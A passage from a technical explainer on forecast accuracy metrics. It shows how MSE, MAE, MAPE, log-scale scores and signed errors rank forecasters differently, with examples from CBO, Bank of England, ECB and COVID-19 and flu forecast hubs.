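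Each metric ranks a different forecast first, although all three forecasts are based on the same information. Repeating the exercise with $s = 0.1$ gives MAPEs within 0.1 percentage points of each other. Forecasters are usually much less certain when a series is moving fast, so the three forecasts would be almost indistinguishable in a calm period but clearly different in a turbulent one.

A forecaster's choice of summary can matter more than these figures suggest, because some outcomes have even wider distributions. Rostami-Tabar (2026), in *What Is the Best Point Forecast?*, plots a lognormal series for which the best forecasts under MSE, MAE and MAPE are about 4.5, 2.5 and 1.

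Electricity prices provide a mild real-world example. *Leveraging Continuous Trade Data for Intraday Imbalance Price Forecasting* (2026) compares models of the price that traders pay for deviating from their schedules. The paper uses the median of each model's predicted distribution as its point forecast and scores it by both MAE and RMSE. Only one model, a penalised linear regression, targets the mean. In one set-up, its RMSE is close to those of the models that target the median, and at one lead time it is lower. The paper describes this as expected, because RMSE rewards forecasts of the mean.

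### A simulation in which ignorance wins

Gneiting shows how far a mismatch between report and metric can distort a ranking. The simulated series is a volatile daily asset value, $Y_t = Z_t^2$, where $Z_t$ is normal with mean 0 and a variance that changes every day:

$$\sigma_t^2 = 0.20\,Z_{t-1}^2 + 0.75\,\sigma_{t-1}^2 + 0.05.$$

A large value today raises tomorrow's variance, so the series alternates between calm and turbulent stretches. Given the day's variance, the mean of $Y_t$ is $\sigma_t^2$, which averages 1 in the long run.

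Three forecasters predict the next day's value 100,000 times. The "statistician" knows the process and reports the true mean, $\sigma_t^2$. The "optimist" always says 5 and the "pessimist" always says 0.05. Gneiting adds "Mr. Bayes", who knows both the process and the metric, and reports the forecast that minimizes the metric's expected value. The table gives the average losses. Relative error divides the miss by the forecast, while percentage error divides it by the actual value. A percentage error of 1 means 100%.

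| Forecaster | Squared error | Absolute error | Percentage error | Relative error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Statistician | 5.07 | 0.97 | 258,000 | 0.97 |
| Optimist | 22.73 | 4.35 | 1,396,000 | 0.87 |
| Pessimist | 7.61 | 0.96 | 14,000 | 19.24 |
| Mr. Bayes | 5.07 | 0.86 | 1.00 | 0.75 |

Among the forecasters other than Mr. Bayes, the statistician does best only on squared error. The pessimist, who always forecasts a twentieth of the average value, does best on absolute and percentage error. The optimist does best on relative error, because that metric divides by the forecast, and the optimist's forecast is high.

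The enormous percentage errors come from days on which the value was almost zero, which is common for the square of a normal variable. On such a day the percentage error is roughly the forecast divided by the actual value. The optimist's forecast is 100 times the pessimist's, so the optimist's score is about 100 times as high too. In theory the expected percentage error is infinite for any forecast above zero, so a second run could produce very different averages. The pessimist would still beat the statistician, though, because $\sigma_t^2$ never drops below 0.2 in this process, so the statistician's forecast is always at least four times the pessimist's.

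The pessimist's lead on absolute error is much smaller, with a score of 0.96 against 0.97 for the forecaster who reports the mean. The median minimizes expected absolute error, and here it is $0.455\,\sigma_t^2$, less than half the mean, so reporting the mean gives a forecast that is much too high for MAE. Mr. Bayes reports the median and scores 0.86, better than the pessimist's uninformed guess.

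Few quantities that businesses forecast are as skewed as this one, which behaves more like a squared daily return than a price. A constant guess will rarely beat an expert on sales data, but it is much more common for a low forecast to beat a well-centred one, as the lognormal case shows.

### Choosing models by MAPE

Tofallis (2015), in *A better measure of relative prediction accuracy for model selection and model estimation*, argues that choosing between methods by MAPE systematically favours those whose predictions are too low, and that practitioners generally don't know this. In the lognormal table, a model that forecasts 22% below the median has a MAPE five points lower than one that forecasts the median exactly.

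Tofallis proposes replacing the percentage error with the log accuracy ratio, the logarithm of the forecast divided by the actual value:

$$q_t = \ln\left(\frac{f_t}{y_t}\right).$$

Squaring $q$ gives the same penalty to a forecast of half the actual value ($q = -0.69$) and a forecast of double ($q = +0.69$). The mean minimizes expected squared error, so the best forecast on the log scale is the mean of $\ln Y$, which converts back to the geometric mean of $Y$. For the lognormal distribution this is the median, 1. With $s = 0.5$, the average of $q^2$ is 0.25 for a forecast of 1 and 0.31 for a forecast of 0.779, so the low model now scores worse.

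In Tofallis's simulations, the log accuracy ratio was far better than MAPE at picking the right model. The simulated errors multiplied the true value instead of adding to it, which is close to the kind of error the ratio is designed for, so the simulations are weaker evidence about series with additive errors.

In the 24-week example, the average of $q^2$ is 0.120 for A and 0.046 for B, so B ranks ahead, reversing the MAPE ranking. The average of $|q|$ is 0.173 for A and 0.213 for B, which puts A ahead again. Using logarithms removes the reward for forecasting low, but the ranking still depends on how heavily the metric weights A's few large misses.

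The geometric mean is also lower than the ordinary mean whenever the outcome is uncertain, so adding up geometric-mean forecasts underestimates the expected total. In the lognormal case with $s = 0.5$, a planner who added up forecasts of 1 would be 12% short of expected sales. More's *Identifying and Overcoming Transformation Bias in Forecasting Models* shows that models fitted to the logarithm or square root of sales systematically under-forecast, and reports that correcting for this improved performance by up to 50%.

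The selection effect also appears in data on shares. *Percentage and Relative Error Measures in Forecast Evaluation* (2016) looks at ways of combining several analysts' stock price forecasts into one. Methods that always produce a number below the analysts' mean or median generally scored better on percentage errors, and methods that always produce a higher number ranked higher on relative errors. The direction of the adjustment was enough to predict which family of metrics would favour a method. (Whether real forecasters lean high or low is a separate matter.)

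### Can forecasters simply aim at the metric?

Announcing the metric in advance could remove this problem, because forecasters could then work out its target and report that. The ranking would again reflect what they know. Gneiting's simulation supports this, since Mr. Bayes has the best score in every column.

Entrants in a 2015 Kaggle contest to forecast sales for the drugstore chain Rossmann adjusted their forecasts to suit the metric, the square root of the average squared percentage error (RMSPE). The forecast that minimizes expected squared percentage error is $E[1/Y]/E[1/Y^2]$. For a lognormal outcome, this is $\exp(-1.5s^2)$ times the median, or 0.985 times the median for $s = 0.1$. *rossmann store sales* (2015) describes an entry that placed 14th out of 3,303 teams with an RMSPE just below 0.11. It multiplied every forecast by 0.98 because that gave the best fit to the public leaderboard.

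Doing this improved scores only slightly because the forecasts were already accurate. At $s = 0.1$, moving from the median to the target lowers the expected RMSPE only from 0.1009 to 0.0998. Another entrant, in *kaggle forecasting*, tested a factor of 0.985 on past data and found that its effect was smaller than the variation between test periods. For a single store, the same model's RMSPE could range from 0.103 to 0.125 depending on the dates.

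Some researchers conclude that the mismatch hardly matters in practice. *Forecasting and loss functions* (1988) found little evidence that fitting models with the same loss used to judge them would change how they compare. *On the selection of forecasting accuracy measures* (2021) compared average rankings in a large empirical study and found only small discrepancies between error measures. The lognormal calculation is compatible with both findings, because the targets are nearly the same when uncertainty is low or outcomes are roughly symmetric. It also implies that an average over many stable series could hide much larger differences on the volatile ones.

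Even when forecasters know the metric and can optimize for it, the forecast that scores best may not be useful. Under percentage error, Mr. Bayes's winning report is $10^{-10}$, which is no use to an investor. *Error measures* warns that the same incentive could tempt a forecaster to cut every number by, for example, 10%. MAE can cause a similar problem for products that rarely sell. If daily demand follows a Poisson distribution (the standard model for counts of independent events) with a mean of 0.6, the median is zero. A forecast of zero every day then has the lowest expected MAE, but a shop that stocked to it would have empty shelves.

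The reply therefore works when forecasters know the metric before they forecast, understand their own uncertainty well enough to calculate the metric's target, and work for someone who needs that target. It fails when analysts later compare forecasts published for other purposes, because a forecaster who reported a mean could not have known that someone would score it by MAPE. It also fails when one forecast has to serve several users, which is why *Forecasting and loss functions* considers matching the two losses impractical.

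Announcing the metrics also doesn't help if two of them have different targets. Gneiting cites plans by the US Census Bureau to check its population estimates against the 2010 census using five measures, including RMSE and MAPE. No single set of estimates can be expected to minimise both. For forecasting contests, Gneiting proposes either letting participants submit a separate number for each metric, or telling them which feature of their uncertainty to report and scoring it only with metrics that have that feature as their target.

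## What does signed error reveal, and what can it hide?

Mean error and MPE can show that a forecaster tends to predict too high or too low, which unsigned metrics can't. This is useful because consistent bias is easy to correct. If forecasts are always 20% too high, the forecaster can scale them down without a better model.

### How much of the squared error is bias

The identity that splits MSE into squared MAE and the variance of the absolute errors also works for signed errors, with the mean error $\bar e$ in place of MAE:

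$$\text{MSE} = \bar e^{\,2} + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}(e_t-\bar e)^2.$$

The first term is the squared bias and the second is the variance of the errors. In the 24-week example, the two forecasters' errors split very differently between these terms.

| | Forecaster A | Forecaster B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| MSE | 17,500 | 2,218.75 |
| Squared mean error | 0 | 1,314.06 |
| Variance of the errors | 17,500 | 904.69 |
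| Share of MSE due to bias | 0% | 59% |

More than half of B's MSE comes from bias, which a user could try to remove. Subtracting the mean error, 36.25 cases, from every forecast removes the bias but leaves the variance of the errors. Dividing every forecast by 1.25 works much better here, because B's errors grow with the number of cases.

| Version of B's forecasts | RMSE | MAE | MAPE |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
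| Original | 47.1 | 36.25 | 23.75% |
| Minus 36.25 | 30.1 | 18.2 | 10.8% |
| Divided by 1.25 | 8.4 | 3.5 | 1% |

After the division, B has no error in the calm weeks, is 4% too low in the turbulent ones, and beats A on MAPE as well as on RMSE and MAE.

These figures overstate the benefit of the correction, because a user can't know the test period's errors in advance and has to estimate the correction from earlier dates. If a user estimates it from weeks 1 to 18 and applies it to weeks 19 to 24, dividing by 1.25 cuts B's RMSE over those six weeks from 83.7 to 16.7, while subtracting the calm-week error of 25 cases cuts it only to 64.2. Both corrections help because B's errors have the same sign in both phases. Real forecasters' errors often change sign, as the Bank of England's wage forecasts below show.

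### How signed errors cancel

Splitting the test period by phase shows that A's mean error of zero hides a strong lean in each direction.

| Weeks | A, mean error | A, MPE | B, mean error | B, MPE |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 to 18 (flat) | 0 | 0% | +25 | +25% |
| 19 to 21 (rise) | −233 | −50% | +93 | +20% |
| 22 to 24 (fall) | +233 | +100% | +47 | +20% |
| All | 0 | +6.25% | +36.25 | +23.75% |

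The decomposition also works within each phase. When the mean error is computed separately for each phase, the squared phase means make up 78% of A's MSE, although the overall mean error contributes nothing. Splitting the phases further can raise this share but never lower it, and the share reaches 100% when every date is its own phase. The choice of phases therefore needs a justification other than the errors themselves.

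A's bias is also harder to remove than B's, because nobody knows in week 21 that cases have peaked. One approach is to adjust the forecast after a run of errors with the same sign. Castle, Doornik and Hendry (2026), in *Could the Bank of England have avoided mis-forecasting UK inflation during 2021–24?*, show that successive large and growing errors of one sign contain the information needed to estimate a change in trend. They attribute the Bank's misses partly to slow reactions and partly to unpredictable shocks.

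A's errors during the rise are such a run. A crude version of the idea, much simpler than theirs, is to apply last week's growth factor again whenever A has missed in the same direction two weeks running. This gives a perfect forecast of 800 in week 21 but a forecast of 1,600 in week 22, when 400 cases occur. That one miss raises A's RMSE over the whole test period from 132.3 to 252.5. Reacting to the sign removes bias during the rise but makes the error at the turn larger, so whether it improves the forecasts overall depends on how long the rise lasts.

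Averaging over several periods can also cancel errors before anyone computes a metric, and even RMSE, which normally prevents cancellation, can't recover them. The Congressional Budget Office, which prepares economic and budget projections for the US Congress, scores its economic forecasts on averages over two or five years. CBO (2023) gives the example of its January 2017 forecast of economic growth, which was 0.1 points too high for 2017 and 0.9 points too low for 2018, for a recorded error of −0.4. Scoring the 24-week example on two-week averages would cut A's RMSE from 132.3 to 61.2, because the misses of −400 and +400 fall in the same pair and cancel. B's would fall only from 47.1 to 45.2.

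Errors in budget projections can also cancel. CBO (2026) compares its projections for 2025 with the outcome. Leaving out customs duties, its updated January 2025 projection was $89 billion too low on revenues and $102 billion too low on spending. Because the deficit is spending minus revenues, these errors mostly cancelled, and the projection missed the deficit by only $13 billion out of $1,977 billion. Someone who saw only the deficit error would not know that the revenue and spending projections were much further off.

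### When mean error and MPE disagree

A's mean error is zero, but its MPE is +6.25% because errors in the falling weeks count double in percentage terms. Its average log error, the mean of $\ln(f_t/y_t)$, is also zero because the three halvings and three doublings cancel.

Mean error and MPE can have opposite signs. Suppose a forecaster is 20 cases too high in each of three weeks with 100 cases, and 160 too low in one week with 800. The mean error is −25 cases and the MPE is +10%, because the forecaster was too high in a typical week but forecast 1,000 cases in total when 1,100 occurred. The mean error is more relevant to a hospital ordering supplies for the whole month, and MPE to cases where each week matters equally, for example when the weeks represent separate small clinics.

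This also means that "unbiased" depends on the average used. In the lognormal case from the previous section, where the median is 1 and $s$ is the standard deviation of $\ln Y$, a constant forecast $x$ has an expected mean error of zero only if it equals the mean, $\exp(s^2/2)$. Its expected MPE is $x\,E[1/Y] - 1$, which is zero when

$$x = \frac{1}{E[1/Y]} = \exp(-s^2/2).$$

With $s = 0.5$, the mean is 1.133 and the forecast that gives an average MPE of zero is 0.882, which is 22% lower. With $s = 0.1$, it is only 1% lower. MAPE also favors low forecasts, and at $s = 0.5$ its best forecast is lower still, at 0.779.

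A non-zero mean error doesn't prove that the forecaster made a mistake. In this example, the median forecast of 1 is too low by 0.133 on average, but it is still right for anyone who wanted a median. Similarly, some central banks publish the single most likely outcome. CBO notes that the Federal Reserve's recent forecasts are of this kind, while CBO's own represent the middle of the range, so the two will differ when the possible outcomes are skewed.

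The choice between the two averages depends partly on units. CBO uses percentage errors for revenues because a $5 billion miss was larger relative to revenues in 1992 than in 2014. For growth, inflation and interest rates, it uses simple differences in percentage points. MPE would be a poor choice for those variables because they can be negative or close to zero.

### Why a score near zero is weak evidence

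Unlike RMSE, MAE and MAPE, a signed average can improve when a forecast gets worse. If B had forecast 90 cases instead of 960 in the peak week, its error there would have been −710 instead of +160. Its mean error would have fallen from +36.25 to zero, the same as A's, while its RMSE would have risen from 47.1 to 149.

A forecaster can have an MPE near zero at any level of accuracy. One who alternates between 50% too high and 50% too low has an MPE of zero and a MAPE of 50%. Ranking forecasters by how close their MPE is to zero favors those whose errors happen to cancel out in the test period, and adding or dropping a few weeks can undo the cancellation. If the 24-week test had stopped at the peak, A's mean error would have been −33.3 cases instead of zero. Signed averages are most useful alongside an accuracy metric, to explain where its score comes from.

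### Testing for bias

A mean error of, say, 0.3 could be a lean or could be luck. The usual test regresses the errors on a constant:

$$e_t = \alpha + u_t.$$

The estimate of $\alpha$ is the mean error. Dividing it by its standard error gives a t-statistic, and in a reasonably large sample, an absolute value above about 2 is evidence of bias at the 5% level.

The difficult part is the standard error. The textbook formula, the standard deviation of the errors divided by $\sqrt n$, assumes that they are independent. Forecast errors seldom are. Two forecasts made a quarter apart, each looking two years ahead, share seven of the eight quarters in which something unexpected can happen, so one shock appears in both errors. A common remedy estimates the variance of the mean as

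$$\widehat{\text{Var}}(\bar e) = \frac{1}{n}\left(\hat\gamma_0 + 2\sum_{j=1}^{m} w_j\,\hat\gamma_j\right), \qquad w_j = 1-\frac{j}{m+1},$$

where $\hat\gamma_0$ is the variance of the errors and $\hat\gamma_j$ is the covariance between errors $j$ dates apart. For B, the ordinary standard error is 6.3 cases. Allowing for correlation up to two weeks apart ($m = 2$) raises it to 8.5, which lowers the t-statistic from 5.8 to 4.3. B's bias is still clear. For A the t-statistic is zero whatever the standard error, because the mean error is zero.

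A t-test on A's errors in the three rising weeks doesn't reject the hypothesis of no bias at the 5% level, even though A was too low by half each week. The errors average −233 with a standard error of 88, so the t-statistic is −2.6. With only three observations, it would have to be beyond ±4.3 to reject the hypothesis.

Such low power is normal when a test period contains one or two episodes. Suppose the correlation between errors is 0.8 for adjacent quarters and falls geometrically as the quarters get further apart. Forty quarters of errors then provide about as much information on the mean as $40 \times (1-0.8)/(1+0.8) \approx 4.4$ independent errors. If a forecaster's true bias is half the standard deviation of the errors, the expected t-statistic is about 1, compared with about 3.2 for 40 independent errors. Monthly data would help little, because they would cover the same number of episodes.

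The Bank of England's *Forecast Evaluation Report* (2026) tests for bias by regressing the Bank's forecast errors on a constant, but its estimates for forecasts made since August 2021 rest on only 13 one-year-ahead errors and five three-years-ahead errors. *Learning from forecast errors*, the technical companion by Abiry, Hurley and colleagues (2026), accepts that the traditional tests need longer samples to give meaningful conclusions. The Bank also warns that a few exceptionally large shocks in one direction can make a sound forecast look biased in hindsight, and points out that the alternative models it tested show a similar bias in inflation and wages after 2020. This is reasonable evidence against a fault specific to the Bank, but it can't rule out one that all the models share.

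A separate test checks whether adding a constant to the forecasts or rescaling them, much like the two corrections tried on B, would have made them more accurate. Over 2015–25, the Bank's two-years-ahead inflation forecasts narrowly passed at the 5% level (p = 0.09), but its two-years-ahead wage forecasts failed.

### What the sign showed in official records

In CBO's record, two forecasters have indistinguishable RMSEs but different biases. CBO computes errors as forecast minus actual, as here. The table compares CBO's five-year forecasts with those of the Administration (the White House), in percentage points. Both sets cover forecasts made from 1983 or 1984 to 2018. The last two columns come from applying the MSE decomposition to the rounded published figures, so they are approximate.

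| Forecast | Mean error, CBO | Mean error, Administration | RMSE, CBO | RMSE, Administration | Bias share, CBO | Bias share, Administration |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3-month Treasury bill rate | +1.2 | +0.8 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 56% | 25% |
| 10-year Treasury note rate | +0.9 | +0.5 | 1.2 | 1.3 | 56% | 15% |
| Consumer price inflation | +0.2 | +0.1 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 11% | 2% |

CBO and the Administration had equal RMSEs on the 3-month rate, but over half of CBO's MSE came from forecasting too high. On the 10-year rate, CBO had the lower RMSE, but the Administration's mean error was closer to zero. CBO's errors were more consistent in size and direction. The middle two-thirds of them spanned 1.2 percentage points, compared with 2.4 for the Administration's.

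CBO names the long downward trend in interest rates as one source of these errors. Subtracting a point from every forecast now would help only if rates kept missing forecasts in the same direction. CBO cautions that changes in its methods make it hard to infer the direction of future errors from past ones.

CBO's two-year inflation forecasts for 1981–2021 had a mean error of 0.1 percentage points and an RMSE of 1.1, so bias explains less than 1% of the MSE. CBO points out that a small average error can come from large overestimates and underestimates that offset each other.

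The size of the bias also affects how CBO describes uncertainty. CBO normally uses RMSE as the half-width of a range meant to contain the outcome about two thirds of the time. When the mean error is at least 0.3 times the RMSE, so that bias makes up at least 9% of the MSE, it instead uses half the spread of the middle two thirds of past errors. For the five-year forecast of the 3-month rate, this narrows the range from 1.6 percentage points either side to 1.25. A footnote in the review gives the decomposition for RMSE, but it holds for MSE. CBO (2025) has since updated the record and added the Survey of Professional Forecasters to the comparison.

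The Bank of England's record shows that forecast bias can change direction. The Bank calculates errors as outcome minus forecast, so the table reverses their signs. The errors are for two-years-ahead forecasts, in percentage points, and the bias shares are again approximate because they are calculated from rounded figures.

| Variable | Period | RMSE | Mean error | Bias share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
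| Inflation | 2015–19 | 0.6 | −0.1 | 3% |
| Inflation | 2022–25 | 4.9 | −3.9 | 63% |
| Wage growth | 2015–19 | 1.2 | +0.8 | 44% |
| Wage growth | 2022–25 | 3.4 | −3.1 | 83% |
| Unemployment rate | 2015–19 | 0.9 | +0.8 | 79% |
| Unemployment rate | 2022–25 | 0.7 | +0.5 | 51% |

RMSE shows that wage forecasts became much less accurate. The sign of the error shows that they also went from too high to too low, so a correction based on the 2015–19 errors would have made the 2022–25 forecasts worse. Subtracting 0.8 points from every wage forecast in 2022–25 would have raised the RMSE from 3.4 to about 4.1. The same kind of correction would have cut the RMSE for unemployment from 0.7 to about 0.6, because those forecasts stayed too high. A user could not have known from the 2015–19 figures which of the two corrections to trust.

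The size of the inflation bias also depends heavily on the period covered. At the two-year horizon, forecasts made since August 2021 were too low by nearly 2 points on average, half the figure in the table. They cover late 2023 onward, so they leave out the late-2022 inflation peak, which suggests that the larger figure includes it. The Bank's August 2021 forecast for that peak was 8.2 points too low, and its staff attribute about half of the miss to energy prices.

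The Bank's record looks much better on relative accuracy. At horizons of two and three years, external forecasters' inflation forecasts had about the same RMSEs as the Bank's. *Forecasting for monetary policy* (Coroneo, 2025) also finds that the Bank's inflation forecasts remained accurate relative to common benchmarks despite the large recent errors. A ratio of RMSEs near 1 means that neither the Bank nor the external forecasters did clearly better, but it can't show that both were too low at once, which mattered more for setting interest rates.

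The closest example to forecaster A is in the European Central Bank's review of its staff's inflation errors from 2021 to 2023 (ECB, 2024), which looks mainly at forecasts one quarter ahead. Errors were large from mid-2021 until early 2023, and an unsigned metric would show this as one long failure. Signed errors separate it into two phases, because all the major forecasters strongly under-predicted the surge in 2021–22 and were then surprised by the speed of the fall in the first quarter of 2023. After that, the errors were considerably smaller and less systematic.

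The signs of the errors also help to identify their cause. Forecasts of consumer energy prices depend on assumptions about oil and gas prices, but wrong assumptions don't fully explain the errors. The ECB calculates that even with perfect knowledge of oil and gas prices, its models would have significantly under-predicted energy inflation in 2022 and strongly over-predicted it in early 2023. The models were therefore misjudging, in both directions, how wholesale prices reach household bills. The ECB suggests that complex price-setting rules and government support measures are likely reasons.

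Before the surge, the errors had gone in the opposite direction. ECB (2019) reports that staff had persistently over-projected inflation excluding energy and food since 2013. Chahad, Hofmann-Drahonsky and colleagues (2024), in *The empirical performance of ECB/Eurosystem staff inflation projections since 2000*, find occasional bias over the longer period and suggest that rigidity in the projections may explain part of it. If rigid projections are slow to follow the data, they will be too high while inflation falls and too low while it rises, and averaging the signed errors over both periods will understate the problem.

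## How did rankings of epidemic forecasts change with the scale of the score?

Epidemic forecasts tend to be too low while an epidemic is growing and too high while it is shrinking, as inflation forecasts were in 2021–23. Lopez, Cramer and colleagues (2024) found this pattern in most of the teams they evaluated in *Challenges of COVID-19 Case Forecasting in the US, 2020–2021*. Epidemics also switch between quiet and explosive phases several times within a couple of years, and dozens of teams forecast the same weeks. Epidemics are therefore the clearest real example of a mixed test period like the one in the 24-week example.

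### Scoring a forecast that gives a range

Most of these teams submit their forecasts to a hub, a project that collects forecasts from many groups in a common format every week. Hubs ask for a set of quantiles, values that the outcome should stay below with a stated probability. The 50% quantile is the median.

The weighted interval score (WIS) extends absolute error to such a set. If $q_k$ is the forecast for the quantile with probability $\tau_k$, and there are $K$ quantiles, then

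$$\text{WIS} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} 2\left(\mathbf{1}[y \le q_k] - \tau_k\right)(q_k - y),$$

where $\mathbf{1}[y \le q_k]$ is 1 if the outcome is at or below the quantile and 0 otherwise. With the median alone, this is just the absolute error.

Suppose a forecaster gives 300, 400 and 600 cases as the 25%, 50% and 75% quantiles. The WIS is 317 if 800 cases occur and 50 if 400 occur. A forecaster who gave 400 for all three quantiles would score 400 if 800 occur and 0 if 400 occur. WIS therefore penalises both unnecessary width and misplaced confidence. Like MAE, it is in the units of the data, so it tends to be largest when counts are high.

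### Scoring growth instead of counts

In *Scoring epidemiological forecasts on transformed scales*, Bosse, Abbott and colleagues (2023) propose taking the logarithm of every forecast quantile and of the outcome before computing the WIS. They call this a score on the log scale, as opposed to the natural scale of raw counts.

The logarithm turns a forecast of a count into a forecast of a growth rate. If $y_0$ is the latest known count and cases grow at an average rate $r$ per week, the count after $t$ weeks is $y_0 e^{rt}$. A forecaster who expects a rate $\hat r$ predicts $y_0 e^{\hat r t}$. The starting count cancels out of the log error:

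$$\left|\ln(y_0 e^{\hat r t}) - \ln(y_0 e^{rt})\right| = t\,|\hat r - r|.$$

For a one-week-ahead forecast, the log error is exactly the error in the weekly growth rate.

Scores on the natural scale penalize overestimating the growth rate more than underestimating it by the same amount. Suppose there are 100 cases now and they double every week, so there are 400 in two weeks. A forecaster whose weekly growth rate is 0.2 too high predicts 597 cases and misses by 197, while one whose rate is 0.2 too low predicts 268 and misses by 132. On the log scale, both errors are 0.4.

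In the 24-week example, A's mean absolute log error is 0.173 and B's is 0.213, so A is ahead on the log scale, as it is on MAPE. The two metrics still weight A's misses differently:

| A's loss | Week 19 (cases rise from 100 to 200) | Week 22 (cases fall from 800 to 400) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Absolute error | 100 | 400 |
| Percentage error | 50% | 100% |
| Log error | 0.69 | 0.69 |

A misses the start of the wave in week 19 and the downturn in week 22. The week 22 error is four times as large as the week 19 error in absolute terms and twice as large in percentage terms, but the two errors are equal on the log scale.

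Changing from counts to logarithms doesn't change what an honest forecaster should report, because the logarithm of the median is the median of the logarithm, and the same holds for every other quantile. Forecasters who submitted quantiles without knowing which scale would apply are therefore not at a disadvantage, unlike a forecaster who reported a median and is then scored by MAPE. Bosse and colleagues warn that two apparently similar procedures, dividing a score by the value that later occurred and taking the logarithm of the score instead of the data, can reward dishonest forecasts. In their simulation of the second procedure, a forecaster who knew that the spread of outcomes was 1 got the best score by reporting a spread of 0.9.

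### Seven models in 32 European countries

Bosse and colleagues applied both scales to forecasts from the European COVID-19 Forecast Hub. Between March 2021 and December 2022, teams forecast weekly cases and deaths one to four weeks ahead, with 23 quantiles per forecast. Seven models had submitted forecasts for both targets in 32 countries on at least 46 dates. They included the hub's baseline, which carries the latest count forward, and its ensemble, which combines the submitted forecasts.

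Not every model covered every date, so Bosse and colleagues compared models in pairs. For each pair, they divided one model's average score by the other's, using only the forecasts that both had made. A model's relative skill is the geometric mean of its ratios, and lower is better.

On a single forecast (one country, date and target), the two scales ranked the models in nearly the same order. We would expect this for point forecasts, because if two are both too high or both too low, the closer one is closer on any scale that keeps numbers in order. The ranking can change only when the outcome lies between them. If 400 cases occur, a forecast of 200 is closer than one of 650 in cases (off by 200 against 250), but further away on the log scale (0.69 against 0.49).

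When scores were averaged over many dates and countries, the models ranked quite differently on the natural and log scales, and the differences grew with the forecast horizon. Natural-scale scores rose with the number of cases, so large countries and peak weeks made up most of the total. For example, the ensemble's two-week-ahead forecasts for Germany predicted further growth as cases fell in May 2022, which added a great deal to the natural-scale score. The forecasts also missed the rise of July 2021, but this added little because case counts were still low. On the log scale, missed peaks mattered less and missed upswings mattered more.

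The hub ensemble ranked first on both scales, for both cases and deaths. In the case rankings, the ILM-EKF model and the baseline changed the most. ILM-EKF often overshot, which the log scale penalises less, so its relative skill improved. The baseline's relative skill got worse because it often gave substantial probability to zero cases. A range that reaches down to zero is extremely wide in relative terms, and the WIS penalises width. The baseline's death forecasts seem to have scored worse for the same reason. Bosse and colleagues could not find clear reasons for the changes in the other models' scores.

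They also measured how scores grow with the size of the outbreak, which amounts to estimating the exponent $b$ in the power rule for date weights. They regressed the logarithm of the ensemble's WIS on the logarithm of its median forecast and found exponents between 0.83 and 0.89 for cases and deaths at all four horizons, slightly above the 0.8 implied by the river-flow data. At the two-week exponent for cases, 0.877, a forecast of 100,000 cases typically has a natural-scale score about 3,200 times as large as a forecast of 10. On the log scale, the smaller forecast has the larger score, by a factor of about 2. Taking logarithms therefore gives all targets nearly equal weight, with slightly more on small outbreaks.

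### Zeros, small counts and removed data

The logarithm of zero is undefined, so Bosse and colleagues added 1 to every forecast and outcome. The choice of constant matters when counts are small, but by their rule of thumb it makes little difference to values more than five times the constant and almost none to values more than 50 times the constant. With a constant of 0.001, the smallest countries had the most weight in the average. With a very large constant, the weights were close to those on the natural scale.

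The choice of constant can change which forecast ranks first. In the 24-week example, adding 1 changes almost nothing, and adding 50 still leaves A ahead (0.145 against 0.154). Adding 100, which is as large as the calm-week count, puts B ahead (0.122 against 0.125).

Bosse and colleagues removed the European counts that the hub had marked as anomalies, along with any remaining negative counts. Together these made up about 13% of the weeks in an average country. They also removed a few extremely inaccurate forecasts, less than 0.2% of any model's total, because these influenced the averages too much. They say that an ordinary evaluation should keep such forecasts, so their comparison shows how the scale affects rankings when extreme errors are left out and isn't a final ranking of the models.

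### A flu comparison in which the leaders stayed the same

The choice of scale mattered less at the top of the US flu rankings. Mathis, Webber and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of FluSight influenza forecasting in the 2021–22 and 2022–23 seasons*, scored FluSight forecasts of weekly hospital admissions. FluSight is the flu forecasting hub of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). In each season, the same five models led on both scales, although their order changed slightly in 2022–23.

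Further down, there were large changes. The scores below are relative WIS, where 1 equals the baseline and lower is better.

| Model | Season | Natural scale | Log scale |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GT-FluFNP | 2021–22 | 1.03 | 0.98 |
| CU-ensemble | 2021–22 | 1.08 | 0.98 |
| CEPH-Rtrend_fluH | 2022–23 | 0.84 | 1.07 |
| UNC_IDD-InfluPaint | 2022–23 | 1.05 | 0.96 |
| JHU_IDD-CovidSP | 2022–23 | 1.88 | 0.82 |

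JHU_IDD-CovidSP had the worst natural-scale score of all 18 models in 2022–23 but clearly beat the baseline on the log scale. Its median forecasts missed by 175 admissions on average, against 80 for the baseline. Such a high average miss despite good relative accuracy suggests a limited number of very large errors in big states or peak weeks. Mathis and colleagues write that every team kept its rank in 2021–22, but their published scores show changes below the leaders. Six models beat the baseline on the natural scale that season, and eight beat it on the log scale.

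They had expected the log scale to matter more in 2022–23, when admissions rose sharply in the autumn. They suggest that it didn't because the models may all have missed the initial rise. Another possible explanation is that the top-ranked models were closer to the outcome in most states and weeks, so changing the weights would make little difference.

### Different leaders in different phases

Lopez and colleagues evaluated 9.7 million forecasts of weekly COVID-19 cases from July 2020 to December 2021, of which 9.4 million were for US counties and the rest for states and the whole country. Only seven of 22 teams beat the baseline on the weighted interval score (WIS) for states, and 11 did so nationally.

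To compare phases, they used estimates of the reproduction number, the average number of people each case infects. They labelled a state's week as increasing if this number was very probably above 1 and as decreasing if it was very probably below 1. Weeks between a rise and a fall were peaks, and weeks between a fall and a rise were nadirs. (Nobody knows these labels when making the forecast, and grouping weeks by what happened can favour forecasters who habitually predict change.)

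Most models beat the baseline's average over all phases at peaks and nadirs, but did worse than it during rises and falls. The forecast ranges were least reliable during growth. A 95% range should contain the outcome 95% of the time, but coverage fell below 50% as the winter 2020, Delta and Omicron waves grew. Only two models, the hub's own ensemble and another ensemble called LNQ-ens1, beat the baseline's average in all four phases. LNQ-ens1 stopped submitting in June 2021, before the Delta wave, so its record omits some of the hardest weeks.

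The baseline's central forecast was flat, and Lopez and colleagues attribute its lead over most teams in the rising and falling phases to its wider ranges. A comparison of point forecasts alone could therefore have ranked some of these teams differently. The phase comparison also takes logarithms after computing the WIS, which Bosse and colleagues warn against because it favours slightly overconfident forecasts. The distortion was small in their simulation, so it probably didn't create the baseline's lead, particularly as the teams' ranges were too narrow.

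In *Accuracy of US CDC COVID-19 forecasting models*, Chharia, Jeevan and colleagues (2024) divided much the same period into four waves and ranked national four-week-ahead forecasts by MAPE. A different model had the lowest MAPE in each wave. The static baseline repeats the latest count, and a second baseline extends the latest trend in a straight line.

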